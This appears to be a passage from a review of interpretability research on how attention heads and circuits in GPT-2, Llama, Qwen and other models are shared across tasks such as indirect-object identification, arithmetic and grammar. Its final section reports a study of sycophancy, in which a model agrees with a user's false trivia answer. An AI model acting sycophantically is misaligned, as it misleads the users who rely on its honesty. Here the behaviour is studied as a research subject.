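- Across all heads outside the intervention, those with a larger original effect on the logits also tended to show a larger increase in their contribution (a rank correlation of 0.69).

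The negative mover head can't have caused the change in attention. It is in layer 19, and the main mover heads are in layers 15 to 19, so its output doesn't reach them. The change must have come from the inhibition heads.

The repair experiment is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap. Li and Subramani object to inferring a shared algorithm from shared components, because they find overlapping circuits even for tasks as different as addition and the science questions of the ARC test. Their objection has less force against the repair experiment, in which Merullo and colleagues used an account of how two types of head interact on names to predict how they would interact on colors. The prediction was right, so the two tasks share the *roles* of the heads as well as the heads themselves.

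This connection works on Colored Objects when researchers activate it from outside, but the experiment does not show that GPT-2 Medium uses it there on its own. Without the intervention, the model answers without useful inhibition and gets about half of the questions wrong.

### A task on which the inhibition heads act by themselves

A follow-up paper, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), fills part of this gap. It returns to GPT-2 small with a "laundry list" task, in which the prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. On this task, the inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects without any intervention.

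The study also explains how a mechanism for names could work for other things. Each inhibition head affects 9.9, one of the mover heads, mostly through a single direction in the residual stream. On IOI, moving an inhibition head's output one way along this direction made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the mover head avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. The signal is therefore something like "not the first item", which is equally useful for people, colors and laundry items.

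One direction wasn't enough for more than two items, so the researchers had to vary three together. Setting them according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. Accuracy on eight-object lists rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four. At around nine or ten objects, the regions for different positions became small and fragmented, which might help explain why the model struggles with long lists.

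The researchers designed this task to activate the inhibition heads, so it can't show how often the model uses them. But they also ran the model on ordinary web text, where the heads were active mostly in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of IOI prompts.

### Two tasks with less in common

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for Greater-Than (the year-completion task) and one for World Capitals (with prompts such as "The capital of France is").

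| Task | Components in circuit | Shared with IOI | Shared with Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 18 | 3 (17%) | 4 (22%) |
| World Capitals | 16 | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) |

Greater-Than shares three induction heads with both IOI and Colored Objects, and a mover head, 14.14, with Colored Objects. Elsewhere in their appendix, Merullo and colleagues also list 14.14 among the IOI mover heads, which would bring Greater-Than's overlap with IOI to four heads. The late MLP blocks do most of the numerical comparison, much as Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in GPT-2 small (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023).

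For World Capitals, all four shared components are mover heads. Merullo and colleagues had predicted this from earlier work on how models recall facts. Early MLP blocks build up information about France at the position of "France", and later heads attend to that position and promote "Paris". The last step resembles what the mover heads do with names and colors, even though "Paris" doesn't appear in the prompt.

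However, the percentages in the table make these tasks look more different from the first two than they are. The appendix lists 18 components for Greater-Than and 16 for World Capitals, and 9 in each list are MLP blocks. None of these could have matched, because the search for the other two circuits covered only attention heads. Among attention heads alone, 3 or 4 of 9 overlap for Greater-Than and 4 of 7 for World Capitals. Chance would give less than one overlapping head in each case.

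This is still well below the 25 of 28 heads that Colored Objects shares with IOI, so the pairs do differ, but by less than comparing 78% with 17–25% suggests. The heads that recur are induction heads and mover heads, which one would expect to be useful for many purposes.

### Limits of the result

The 78% overlap is not an estimate for a typical pair of tasks. Merullo and colleagues already knew Colored Objects from previous work, and they chose it because its strategy of selecting from a list of candidates resembled the IOI circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the study as proof that reuse can occur, but warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in another setting. That caution seems right, since the result rests on only one pair of tasks.

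The figure also leaves out the MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues let recompute freely during patching, as in the original IOI study. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small could still do IOI well when they removed any single MLP block except the first, but couldn't do it at all when they removed all the later blocks together. The MLP blocks therefore matter collectively, but Merullo and colleagues' study doesn't show whether they do the same thing on both tasks. Including whole blocks might raise the overlap, since most circuits contain most of them.

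The overlap shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2, which is a bigger problem for the claim about specific heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large, all of them mover heads, and none in GPT-2 XL. However, four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads on both IOI and Colored Objects, and one acted as a negative mover head on both. The model seems to have many heads that can perform the same function, with different ones having the largest effect on each task.

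This comparison was preliminary. It covered only the final step of the circuits, and a top ten is a stricter cutoff in a larger model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so the 2% threshold that the researchers used for GPT-2 Medium would have included 24. Some heads missing from one top ten could rank just below it. Even so, the GPT-2 XL result is a reason not to expect the *same head* to recur in large models, and it fits better with the idea that types of head recur.

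### Changing the wording of the IOI prompt

Reuse across tasks would be less impressive if the IOI circuit failed after small changes to its own prompts. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat both names, such as "Anna and David went to the park. Anna felt happy. David gave a key to". This change should break the circuit's algorithm, which depends on only one name being repeated. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original prompts, but still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

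Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses when the receiver's name occurs two or three times. It contained all the heads of the original circuit. The overlap in edges was 92% with two occurrences and 85% with three, and the differences were additional input edges. Surprisingly, the original circuit did better on these prompts than the full model. This is probably because the original circuit includes duplicate detection only at the second mention of the *giver*, so isolating it removes much of the misleading information that the receiver's name is also repeated.

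Two newer studies found larger differences between prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found a separate circuit for each of several IOI variants, such as one with three people instead of two, and ran each circuit on another variant's prompts. In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of circuits transferred in only one direction, and the other transferred in neither. This is compatible with the 100% overlap in heads, because the variants were different and a circuit can fail because it lacks a few edges. But the reuse that Nainani and colleagues found may not extend to other changes in the prompt.

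*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, depending on whether the receiver's name came before or after the giver's. Mover head 9.9 was active in both groups, but the signals it received were very different, with a negative cosine similarity between them. When the receiver came second, several earlier heads marked that name as the second item in a pair, and the mover head used this mark to attend to it. When the receiver came first, the circuit relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

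Part of this difference may be shallower than it seems. If the inhibition signal is a position along one direction, as Merullo and colleagues found in 2024, then "avoid the first name" and "avoid the second name" will point in opposite directions even though the mechanism is the same. But the different cues further upstream suggest that the model also does some of the earlier computation differently, so a mover head can keep its role across prompts even when its target is determined in a different way.

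## Which attention heads work on many tasks?

Mover heads recur in GPT-2's circuits for names, colors and capitals. Researchers have described several other types of head that could be just as widely useful:

| Type of head | What it attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | The token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | A higher score for that token |
| Function-vector | The answers in a prompt's solved examples | A vector that makes later layers do the same task |
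| Retrieval | The part of a long text that answers the question | A copy of the attended token |
| Filter | The items in a list that meet a condition, such as being a fruit | Information from those items |
| Copy-suppression | An earlier token that the model is about to repeat | A lower score for that token |
| Successor | A token from an ordered series, such as "Monday" | A higher score for the next one, "Tuesday" |

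A head can behave like this on a test prompt without mattering much on other tasks. Researchers have to intervene on the head to find out whether it matters, and some early claims changed once they did this in larger models.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token appears again in the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy and raises that token's score. The induction head relies on an earlier head that stores, at each position, which token came before. Since random tokens have no meaning, the test identifies heads that follow a rule that works for any vocabulary.

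The researchers proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant that models predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th. In small models with only attention layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. For their largest models, the researchers had only correlational evidence.

They also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test but matched more abstract patterns. One attended from words in a sentence to the corresponding words in its translation. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. The rule may therefore be "find something similar and predict what followed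 it", with exact repetition as a special case.

Function-vector heads are a competing explanation for how models learn from examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them with prompts that give several word pairs, such as words and their opposites, and then a new word to complete:

1. Run the model on many such prompts for one task and average the output of each head.
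2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert one head's average output into the run on a shuffled prompt and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over all tasks and rank the heads by it.

A task's function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs on that task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers added a vector built from ten heads to prompts with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. With 100 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The same heads thus serve many tasks, but they write a different vector for each. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports such heads in multimodal models too. That study chose the top ten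 heads separately for each relation between objects, so its results don't by themselves show that the relations share heads.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of each type did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. However, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa, so removing many induction heads will also remove some function-vector heads.

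To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on tasks with ten solved examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads had the larger effect on how much predictions improved between the 50th and 500th tokens. The 2022 hypothesis had combined these two abilities, which depend on different heads.

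Induction heads still matter when a model has to pick up regularities in a sequence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn to predict synthetic token sequences. Zeroing the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This control doesn't rule out that some of the impairment came from zeroing induction heads that also score highly as function-vector heads.

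### Heads that encode the task without driving the answer

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that a relation's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts. If the vectors represented a relation such as "antonym" in general, they would be about the same for both formats. The paper tested seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

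The researchers then searched for heads whose output depends on the relation but not on the format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They compared these similarities with a table containing 1 for pairs of prompts with the same relation and 0 for all others. The head's score is the rank correlation between the similarities and the table's entries. A high score means that the head's outputs tend to be more similar when prompts share a relation, even if their format or language differs. A concept vector is the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs.

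Few heads ranked highly on both criteria. In every model, the two top-five lists shared no heads, and the top-20 lists shared at most four. In Llama-3.1-70B, the lists still overlapped more than expected by chance. The top-100 lists shared six heads, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 5,120 heads would share about two.

The vectors also had different effects when the researchers added them to a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". These are the changes in Llama-3.1-70B's probabilities:

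| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| French, open-ended | Beginnings of French words, up to +31 points | "sweet" +54 points |
| English, multiple-choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

Concept vectors gave more consistent results, but they had hardly any effect on prompts without examples. They seem able to strengthen a task already present in the prompt but not to start one. Inserting head outputs from one format into prompts of another again identified the function-vector heads, so the same heads drive the answer across formats, even though much of their output is specific to the format.

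A later study by some of the same researchers, *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), suggests that concept heads matter more than the patching results imply. It tested 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers removed more and more heads of each type and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random heads. The difference peaked at about 43 percentage points for function-vector heads and 21 for concept heads.

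The apparent conflict could come from differences between the interventions. Patching tests whether one head can restore the right answer on a prompt with useless examples, while removal tests whether the model can still do the task without a whole group of heads. The removals were also large, with the peaks at 12.5% and 19.5% of all heads. And because Pinier and colleagues scored the heads again on the new task, their concept heads may not be the same ones that encode antonyms.

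### Heads that find things in the prompt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. They counted a head as copying a token if it attended most to that token at the moment the model produced it. The head's retrieval score is

retrieval score = number of tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies / number of tokens in the hidden sentence

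In all the model families tested, only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, the cutoff for a retrieval head. Fine-tuned models used much the same heads as the models they came from. Some retrieval heads, including 12 in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, were active on every test, while weaker ones were active only for certain parts of the hidden sentence.

Removing the top 50 heads by this score, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50, while removing random heads did much less harm. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing the top heads also lowered scores on questions about news articles. On general knowledge and math questions, removing retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered immediately, but it hurt performance significantly when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Whether a task depends on these heads is therefore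 partly determined by how the model does it, since a model that reasons in writing has to keep looking up the question and what it has already written.

The score detects only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that it can therefore miss heads that find relevant passages by meaning, for example when the answer is a paraphrase. The original definition is still in use, for instance in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve models by optimizing their retrieval heads.

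Filter heads select list items by meaning. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-70B on prompts that give a list and then ask for an item of a certain type, such as the fruit. At the end of the prompt, the heads' queries encode the condition "is a fruit". The researchers copied these queries into a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then preferred the fruit in the new list.

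Heads found using object categories worked almost as well for picking out people by profession (84%), but less well for nationality (50%). They failed for rhyming words (4%), so they seem to handle conditions about meaning but not sound. They are also distinct from function-vector heads, because transplanting the queries of the same number of those heads almost never worked.

The researchers then located filter heads separately on six list tasks and disabled them, using only prompts that the intact model had answered correctly:

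| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without the filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| The same, multiple-choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

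Filter heads are essential for the four selection tasks, and heads identified using one of these tasks mostly work on the others. Counting and checking also require the model to judge which items match, but it can evidently do this in another way.

Even on a selection task, the filter heads lose most of their influence if the question comes before the list. The model can then check each item as it processes the list, mark the ones that match, and use the marks at the end to select an answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by planting the mark on an item that met neither of the conditions used in the test, and the model chose that item. The order of the prompt can therefore change which heads the model relies on, even when the question and answer stay the same.

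### One rule with different outputs

Heads can also look as though they have different roles when they are following the same rule. The clearest example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, analyzed on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. Here is how this works on a proverb and on an IOI prompt:

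| Step | "All's fair in love and" | "Anna and David had lunch at the park. David gave a key to" |
|---|---|---|
| What earlier layers predict | "love" | "Anna" |
| Where head 10.7 attends | "love" | "Anna" |
| What it writes | A lower score for "love" | A lower score for "Anna" |
| Result | It helps the right answer, "war" | It works against the right answer, though not enough to change it |

A circuit analysis would class the head as helpful on the proverb and harmful on IOI, where it is one of GPT-2 small's negative mover heads. Its behavior is easier to understand on varied text, where the model often gives too high a probability to a word that has just appeared. Suppressing these repetitions lowers the model's prediction error overall, even though it hurts performance on IOI.

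To check how much of the head's behavior this rule covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression. They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − (change in predictions when only copy suppression remains) / (change in predictions when the whole head is removed)

The result was 76.9%, counting only the head's direct effect on the predictions. The head also suppresses the expected continuation when a sequence of random tokens repeats, the reverse of what an induction head does, so the rule is probably not specific to names or proverbs.

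In removal experiments, copy suppression can make mover heads look less important than they are. Removing the main mover heads on IOI made earlier layers predict "Anna" less strongly, which weakened the suppression and let the score partly recover. Two copy suppression heads accounted for 39% of the recovery.

Evidence from other models is more limited. In GPT-2 Medium, a weight-based test identified two of the three heads that most strongly suppress the correct answer on IOI. The examples from the Pythia models are weaker.

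### Heads with several roles

Other heads don't fit one rule so well. Gould, Ong and colleagues (*Successor Heads*, 2023) identified successor heads from the models' weights. They passed a token such as "Monday" through the first MLP block and then through one head, as if the head attended only to that token, and checked whether "Tuesday" got the highest score of all the days. A head counts as a successor head if it passes this test for more than half the tokens in eight series, including numbers, months and letters. Such heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

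Several series share part of the mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, the representations of "2", "32", "second" and "February" contain the same feature, which roughly means "ends in 2". Adding and subtracting such features could make the head respond to one number or month as if it were another, but this failed for days and letters.

On ordinary text, the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B turned out to do more than count. The researchers looked at cases where removing its direct effect made the prediction worse:

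- After "14- and", the head raised the score of "15", as expected.
- After "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (", it raised the score of "GS", the start of an acronym.
- In some cases it favored a later item in a series but not the next one, such as "third" after "first".
- In others it favored a token that had already appeared.

Succession accounted for only 38% of the total reduction in prediction error. The other behaviors were defined fairly loosely. For example, a case counted as copying if the right token was among the five the head attended to most, which could sometimes happen by coincidence. The acronym cases are harder to dismiss, because going from "14" to "15" has little in common with turning a phrase into its initials.

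A head's role can also change during training. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Induction appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vectors around step 16,000, after which the heads' induction scores gradually declined. No head changed in the opposite direction. These heads may replace a simple mechanism with a better one, or they may do both jobs and have lower induction scores because their attention has become more varied.

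Yin and Steinhardt think the second explanation is less likely, because models also depend on function-vector heads with low induction scores. This is a good argument that function-vector heads in general don't need induction, but it doesn't show that any particular head has stopped performing it.

### Attention sinks

A head can also appear to work on many tasks when it is doing nothing useful on any of them. Its attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In that case it often puts most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

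Each position in these models can only use information from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the first position doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. A head that attends only to the first token therefore writes the same vector for every prompt that starts with the same token. If a head puts 98% of its attention on the first token in both an addition prompt and a translation prompt, its attention patterns will be nearly identical and its output may be large, but the output will contain almost no information about either task.

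Whether such a head ends up in both circuits depends on the method:

- Comparing attention patterns makes the head look highly active on both tasks.
- Patching gives it a score near zero, because its output is almost the same on the clean and the corrupted prompt.
- Zero ablation takes away a constant that later layers may have come to rely on, so accuracy could drop on every task. The head would then look like a shared component.
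- Mean ablation replaces its output with an average that is almost identical, so little changes.

A head may attend mostly to the first token on some prompts but not others, so it can be idle on one task and influential on another. GPT-2 Medium's negative mover head, for example, is idle on Colored Objects but influential on IOI. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single task, where retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token when the model made up an answer instead of finding the hidden sentence. Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled the filter heads by letting them attend only to a marker at the start of the text, which reduced accuracy on naming the matching item to 22.5%.

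A head that attends to tokens other than the first isn't necessarily useful either. Pinier and colleagues describe "novelty heads", which attend to the odd one out in a sequence, such as the B in AAABAAA. All 17 models had them, and by the study's criterion they made up nearly half of all heads. Yet removing them did less damage on average than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. Novelty heads also weren't especially important on eight other tasks, including retrieval and ordinary prose.

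Pinier and colleagues suggest that novelty heads could be a by-product of every head having to attend to something. However, other heads may have compensated for the missing ones, and the random heads didn't come from the same layers, so location could explain part of the difference. Even so, a head that attends to the same kind of thing in every model and on many prompts is a poor candidate for a shared component until someone shows that the models' answers depend on it.

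## Do similar tasks have more similar circuits than unrelated tasks?

If circuits reflect what a model is doing, tasks that call for the same ability should have similar circuits. The easiest test uses tasks that differ mainly in vocabulary. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) compared how models continue sequences of digits ("1, 2, 3"), number words ("one, two, three") and months ("January, February, March"). They ablated components one at a time and excluded from each circuit those whose ablation made little difference. In GPT-2 small, the three resulting circuits shared a sub-circuit in which some heads detect the members of a sequence and later components predict the next one, much as successor heads do.

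To check that the common part mattered, they ablated its heads, and performance fell on all three sequence tasks. They found a comparable sub-circuit in Llama-2-7B, which also affected performance on Spanish number words and simple word problems.

These three tasks are alike in almost every way, though. They require the same ability, their prompts have the same layout, and the answer is always the next item in a series. To find out which similarities matter, researchers need tasks that share some of these features but not others.

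### Grammar compared with everything else

Hanna and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of this kind. They borrowed a distinction from research on the human brain, where one network of regions responds to grammar and word meaning but not to arithmetic or reasoning about other people. "Formal" tasks need only a command of the language, while "functional" tasks also need things like facts, calculation or keeping track of a situation. If language models had the same division, the circuits for formal tasks would resemble each other and differ from those for functional tasks.

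| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement: "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | IOI: name the person who receives something |
| Pronoun gender: "Maria said that" → "she" | Entity tracking: name the object in a given box |
| Negative polarity: choose between "never" and "ever" | Colored Objects: name an object's color |
| Hypernymy: "Roses are a type of" → "flower" | Greater-Than: complete a year with a later one |
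| Wug test: "one trult", then "two" → "trults" | Country-Capital: "France, whose capital," → "Paris" |

They also ran the capital task in reverse, from city to country. For each task in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they used 500 prompts to find the smallest EAP-IG circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Then they compared every pair of circuits and averaged the results over the models.

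| Pair of tasks | Median IoU of edges | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The median IoU over all pairs was 0.11, well above chance, but formal circuits were hardly more similar to each other than to functional ones.

A few pairs of tasks overlapped more than most. The two capital tasks had an IoU of 0.43, which makes sense because they use the same facts and nearly the same wording. IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking had an average pairwise IoU of 0.27. Merullo and colleagues found that IOI and Colored Objects had similar circuits in GPT-2 Medium, so this similarity also appears in larger, newer models and extends to entity tracking. Hanna and colleagues suggest that all three tasks require the model to keep track of a situation.

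Grouping tasks by their patterns of IoU produced these clusters again, along with a third made up of agreement, negative polarity and the Wug test. However, the next merges combined formal and functional tasks. The grammar cluster joined with Greater-Than, and the cluster of IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking joined with hypernymy.

Recall did not show that functional circuits contain the grammar circuits. Such containment was possible because functional tasks are also posed in sentences, and it would hide the division between the two groups. Most circuits did cover the small circuits for agreement and pronouns, but functional circuits covered those for hypernymy and negative polarity less well. The hypernymy circuit, which is large, covered many functional circuits better than they covered it.

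The researchers also tried two tasks without sentences. One was bare arithmetic ("25 + 3 ="), tested only in Llama 3 8B, and the other was repeating the last of four random tokens. Their IoU with the formal tasks averaged 0.09, close to the 0.11 for ordinary functional tasks, so the small overlap can't simply come from processing English. Arithmetic also didn't overlap especially strongly with Greater-Than, even though both involve numbers.

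### Why does cross-task faithfulness separate the groups?

To compare tasks by cross-task faithfulness, Hanna and colleagues listed how well every circuit performed each task, then grouped the tasks with similar lists. All five formal tasks formed one cluster. Greater-Than, IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking formed another, and the two capital tasks formed a third.

This kind of grouping depends more on the contrast between pairs than on how high the scores are. The median IoU within the formal group is 0.15, only slightly above the 0.11 between groups, so individual pairs easily blur the boundary. The faithfulness medians are no higher, but they differ more, with 0.11 and 0.14 much larger than 0.01 and 0.05. Two formal tasks therefore have similar lists of scores, small and positive from the other formal circuits and near zero from most functional ones.

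The contrast is probably stronger because IoU gives every edge the same weight. Suppose two grammar circuits share 30 edges, five of which have large effects on both tasks, while a grammar circuit and a fact circuit share 30 edges that are unimportant for both tasks. If all the circuits are the same size, both pairs have the same IoU, but only the two grammar circuits will be useful for each other's task.

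A typical formal circuit recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task (median 0.11), so the clusters do not mean that one grammar circuit can replace another. The formal tasks probably share a small set of influential edges within circuits that otherwise differ.

The separation was clearer in circuits built from whole components or from neurons. With components, the agreement and negative-polarity circuits did relatively well on each other's task, the Wug test and the pronoun task. However, circuits built from components are much larger, so they are more likely to include what another task requires.

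The models' accuracy also varied by task. OLMo 7B answered only 42% of entity-tracking prompts and 55% of Colored Objects prompts correctly, and accuracy on IOI ranged from 55% to 79%. Some of the differences between functional circuits could therefore reflect the models' unreliable behavior on these tasks.

### Keeping the input and changing the ability

The ten tasks differ in wording, vocabulary and length as well as in the ability they require. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, designed their tasks to separate these factors. Four of the tasks use the same arithmetic expressions:

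| | Compute the result | Rewrite the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Expression in digits | "4 * 2 + 1" → "9" | "4 * 2 + 1" → "four times two plus one" |
| Expression in words | "four times two plus one" → "nine" | "four times two plus one" → "4 * 2 + 1" |

Only a short instruction at the start of the prompt specifies whether the model should compute or rewrite. The two tasks in each row would have similar circuits if the input determined the circuit, and the two in each column would if the ability did. Tasks on a diagonal share only the notation of the answer.

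The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits for these and six other tasks in five models. They repeated the comparison with three definitions of a circuit: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

IoU was low for most pairs but relatively high for the two computing tasks and for the two rewriting tasks, the pairs that share an ability. Cross-task faithfulness is a more detailed measure. Each of the four circuits can be run on the other three tasks, which gives twelve transfers, four for each kind of similarity. The table below shows the average for each kind, after dividing each transfer's score by the score of the task's own circuit. It uses the scores that Kisako and colleagues give for the 2.5% circuits.

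| Model | Same ability | Same input notation | Same answer notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Circuits for the same ability are almost interchangeable, even when both the input and the answer change notation. Sharing an input makes circuits no more interchangeable than sharing an answer notation does. This is the best evidence so far that circuit similarity depends more on the ability than on the form of the prompt.

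Still, scores of 0.44 to 0.66 are well above zero, mostly because of transfer in one direction. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression scores 0.48 on computing with digits, compared with only 0.60 for the computing circuit itself. The computing circuit scores 0.40 on spelling out, compared with 0.98 for the spelling circuit. One reason could be that both tasks require the model to represent the numbers and carry information about them to the end of the prompt, while computing then requires further steps. Another could be circuit size, since the spelling circuit may contain edges that its own task doesn't need.

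### Are arithmetic and language separate?

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. In Qwen3-8B, the two computing circuits scored between −0.01 and 0.07 on agreement, pronoun gender and hypernymy, so they were almost useless for these tests of grammar and word meaning.

The separation is less clear in the reverse direction. The three linguistic circuits scored 0.23 to 0.29 on computing with digits, or 38% to 48% of the score of that task's own circuit. Any circuit of this size may include some generally useful edges that help arithmetic more than grammar. This seems more plausible than the agreement circuit containing nearly half of the model's arithmetic. The separation was clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where the linguistic circuits scored 0.02 to 0.09 and the computing circuit scored 0.41.

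The linguistic tasks didn't group closely together either. In Qwen3-8B, the agreement circuit scored 0.48 on pronouns and 0.25 on hypernymy, but the hypernymy circuit scored only 0.07 on agreement and 0.08 on pronouns, lower than its 0.29 on arithmetic. Li and Subramani, who ablated circuits instead of isolating them, found even less separation between tasks.

The study included two parsing tasks, neither requiring arithmetic, to look for a mechanism common to both domains. Arithmetic expressions and sentences both have a nested structure. In "6 + 2 * 5", the last two numbers belong together, just as "many" and "students" do in "many students study". The model had to name the part of an expression to calculate first in one task, and the main word of the innermost phrase of a sentence in the other.

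The two parsing circuits barely transferred to each other's tasks. In Qwen3-8B, the expression-parsing circuit scored 0.14 on sentences and the sentence-parsing circuit scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 on their own tasks. Results were similar in the other four models, with no transfer score above 0.26.

More surprisingly, expression parsing had little connection to computing. Its circuit scored 0.24 on computing with digits, the same as the agreement circuit. The computing circuit scored 0.36 on expression parsing, barely more than the pronoun circuit's 0.35. A person working out "6 + 2 * 5" must first decide what to multiply, but the models may not do this as a separate step. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models might compute several terms at once, using memorized results or rules of thumb. If so, tasks that seem closely related to people can have little in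 common inside the model.

The groupings were moderately stable across models. The researchers divided each model's tasks into two to six clusters and compared the groupings between models using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On average, pairs of models scored between 0.45 and 0.63. Llama-3.1-8B differed most from the rest. Gemma-2-2B agreed closely with the two larger Qwen models, so the differences don't simply follow model family or size.

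### Agreeing with a falsehood and recognizing one

Some tasks have similar circuits even though they look like different behaviors, such as agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy) and judging whether an isolated statement is true or false. In the sycophancy task that Pandey used, the user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. The two tasks used different questions, so the overlap between their circuits couldn't come from shared facts.

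Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. Pandey sets out four criteria for counting a head as part of a shared circuit:

1. It ranks among the top heads on both tasks.
2. It writes in similar directions on both tasks, more so than expected by chance.
3. Patching confirms that it affects the model's answers.
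4. Disabling it changes the model's behavior, though Pandey assesses this criterion separately.

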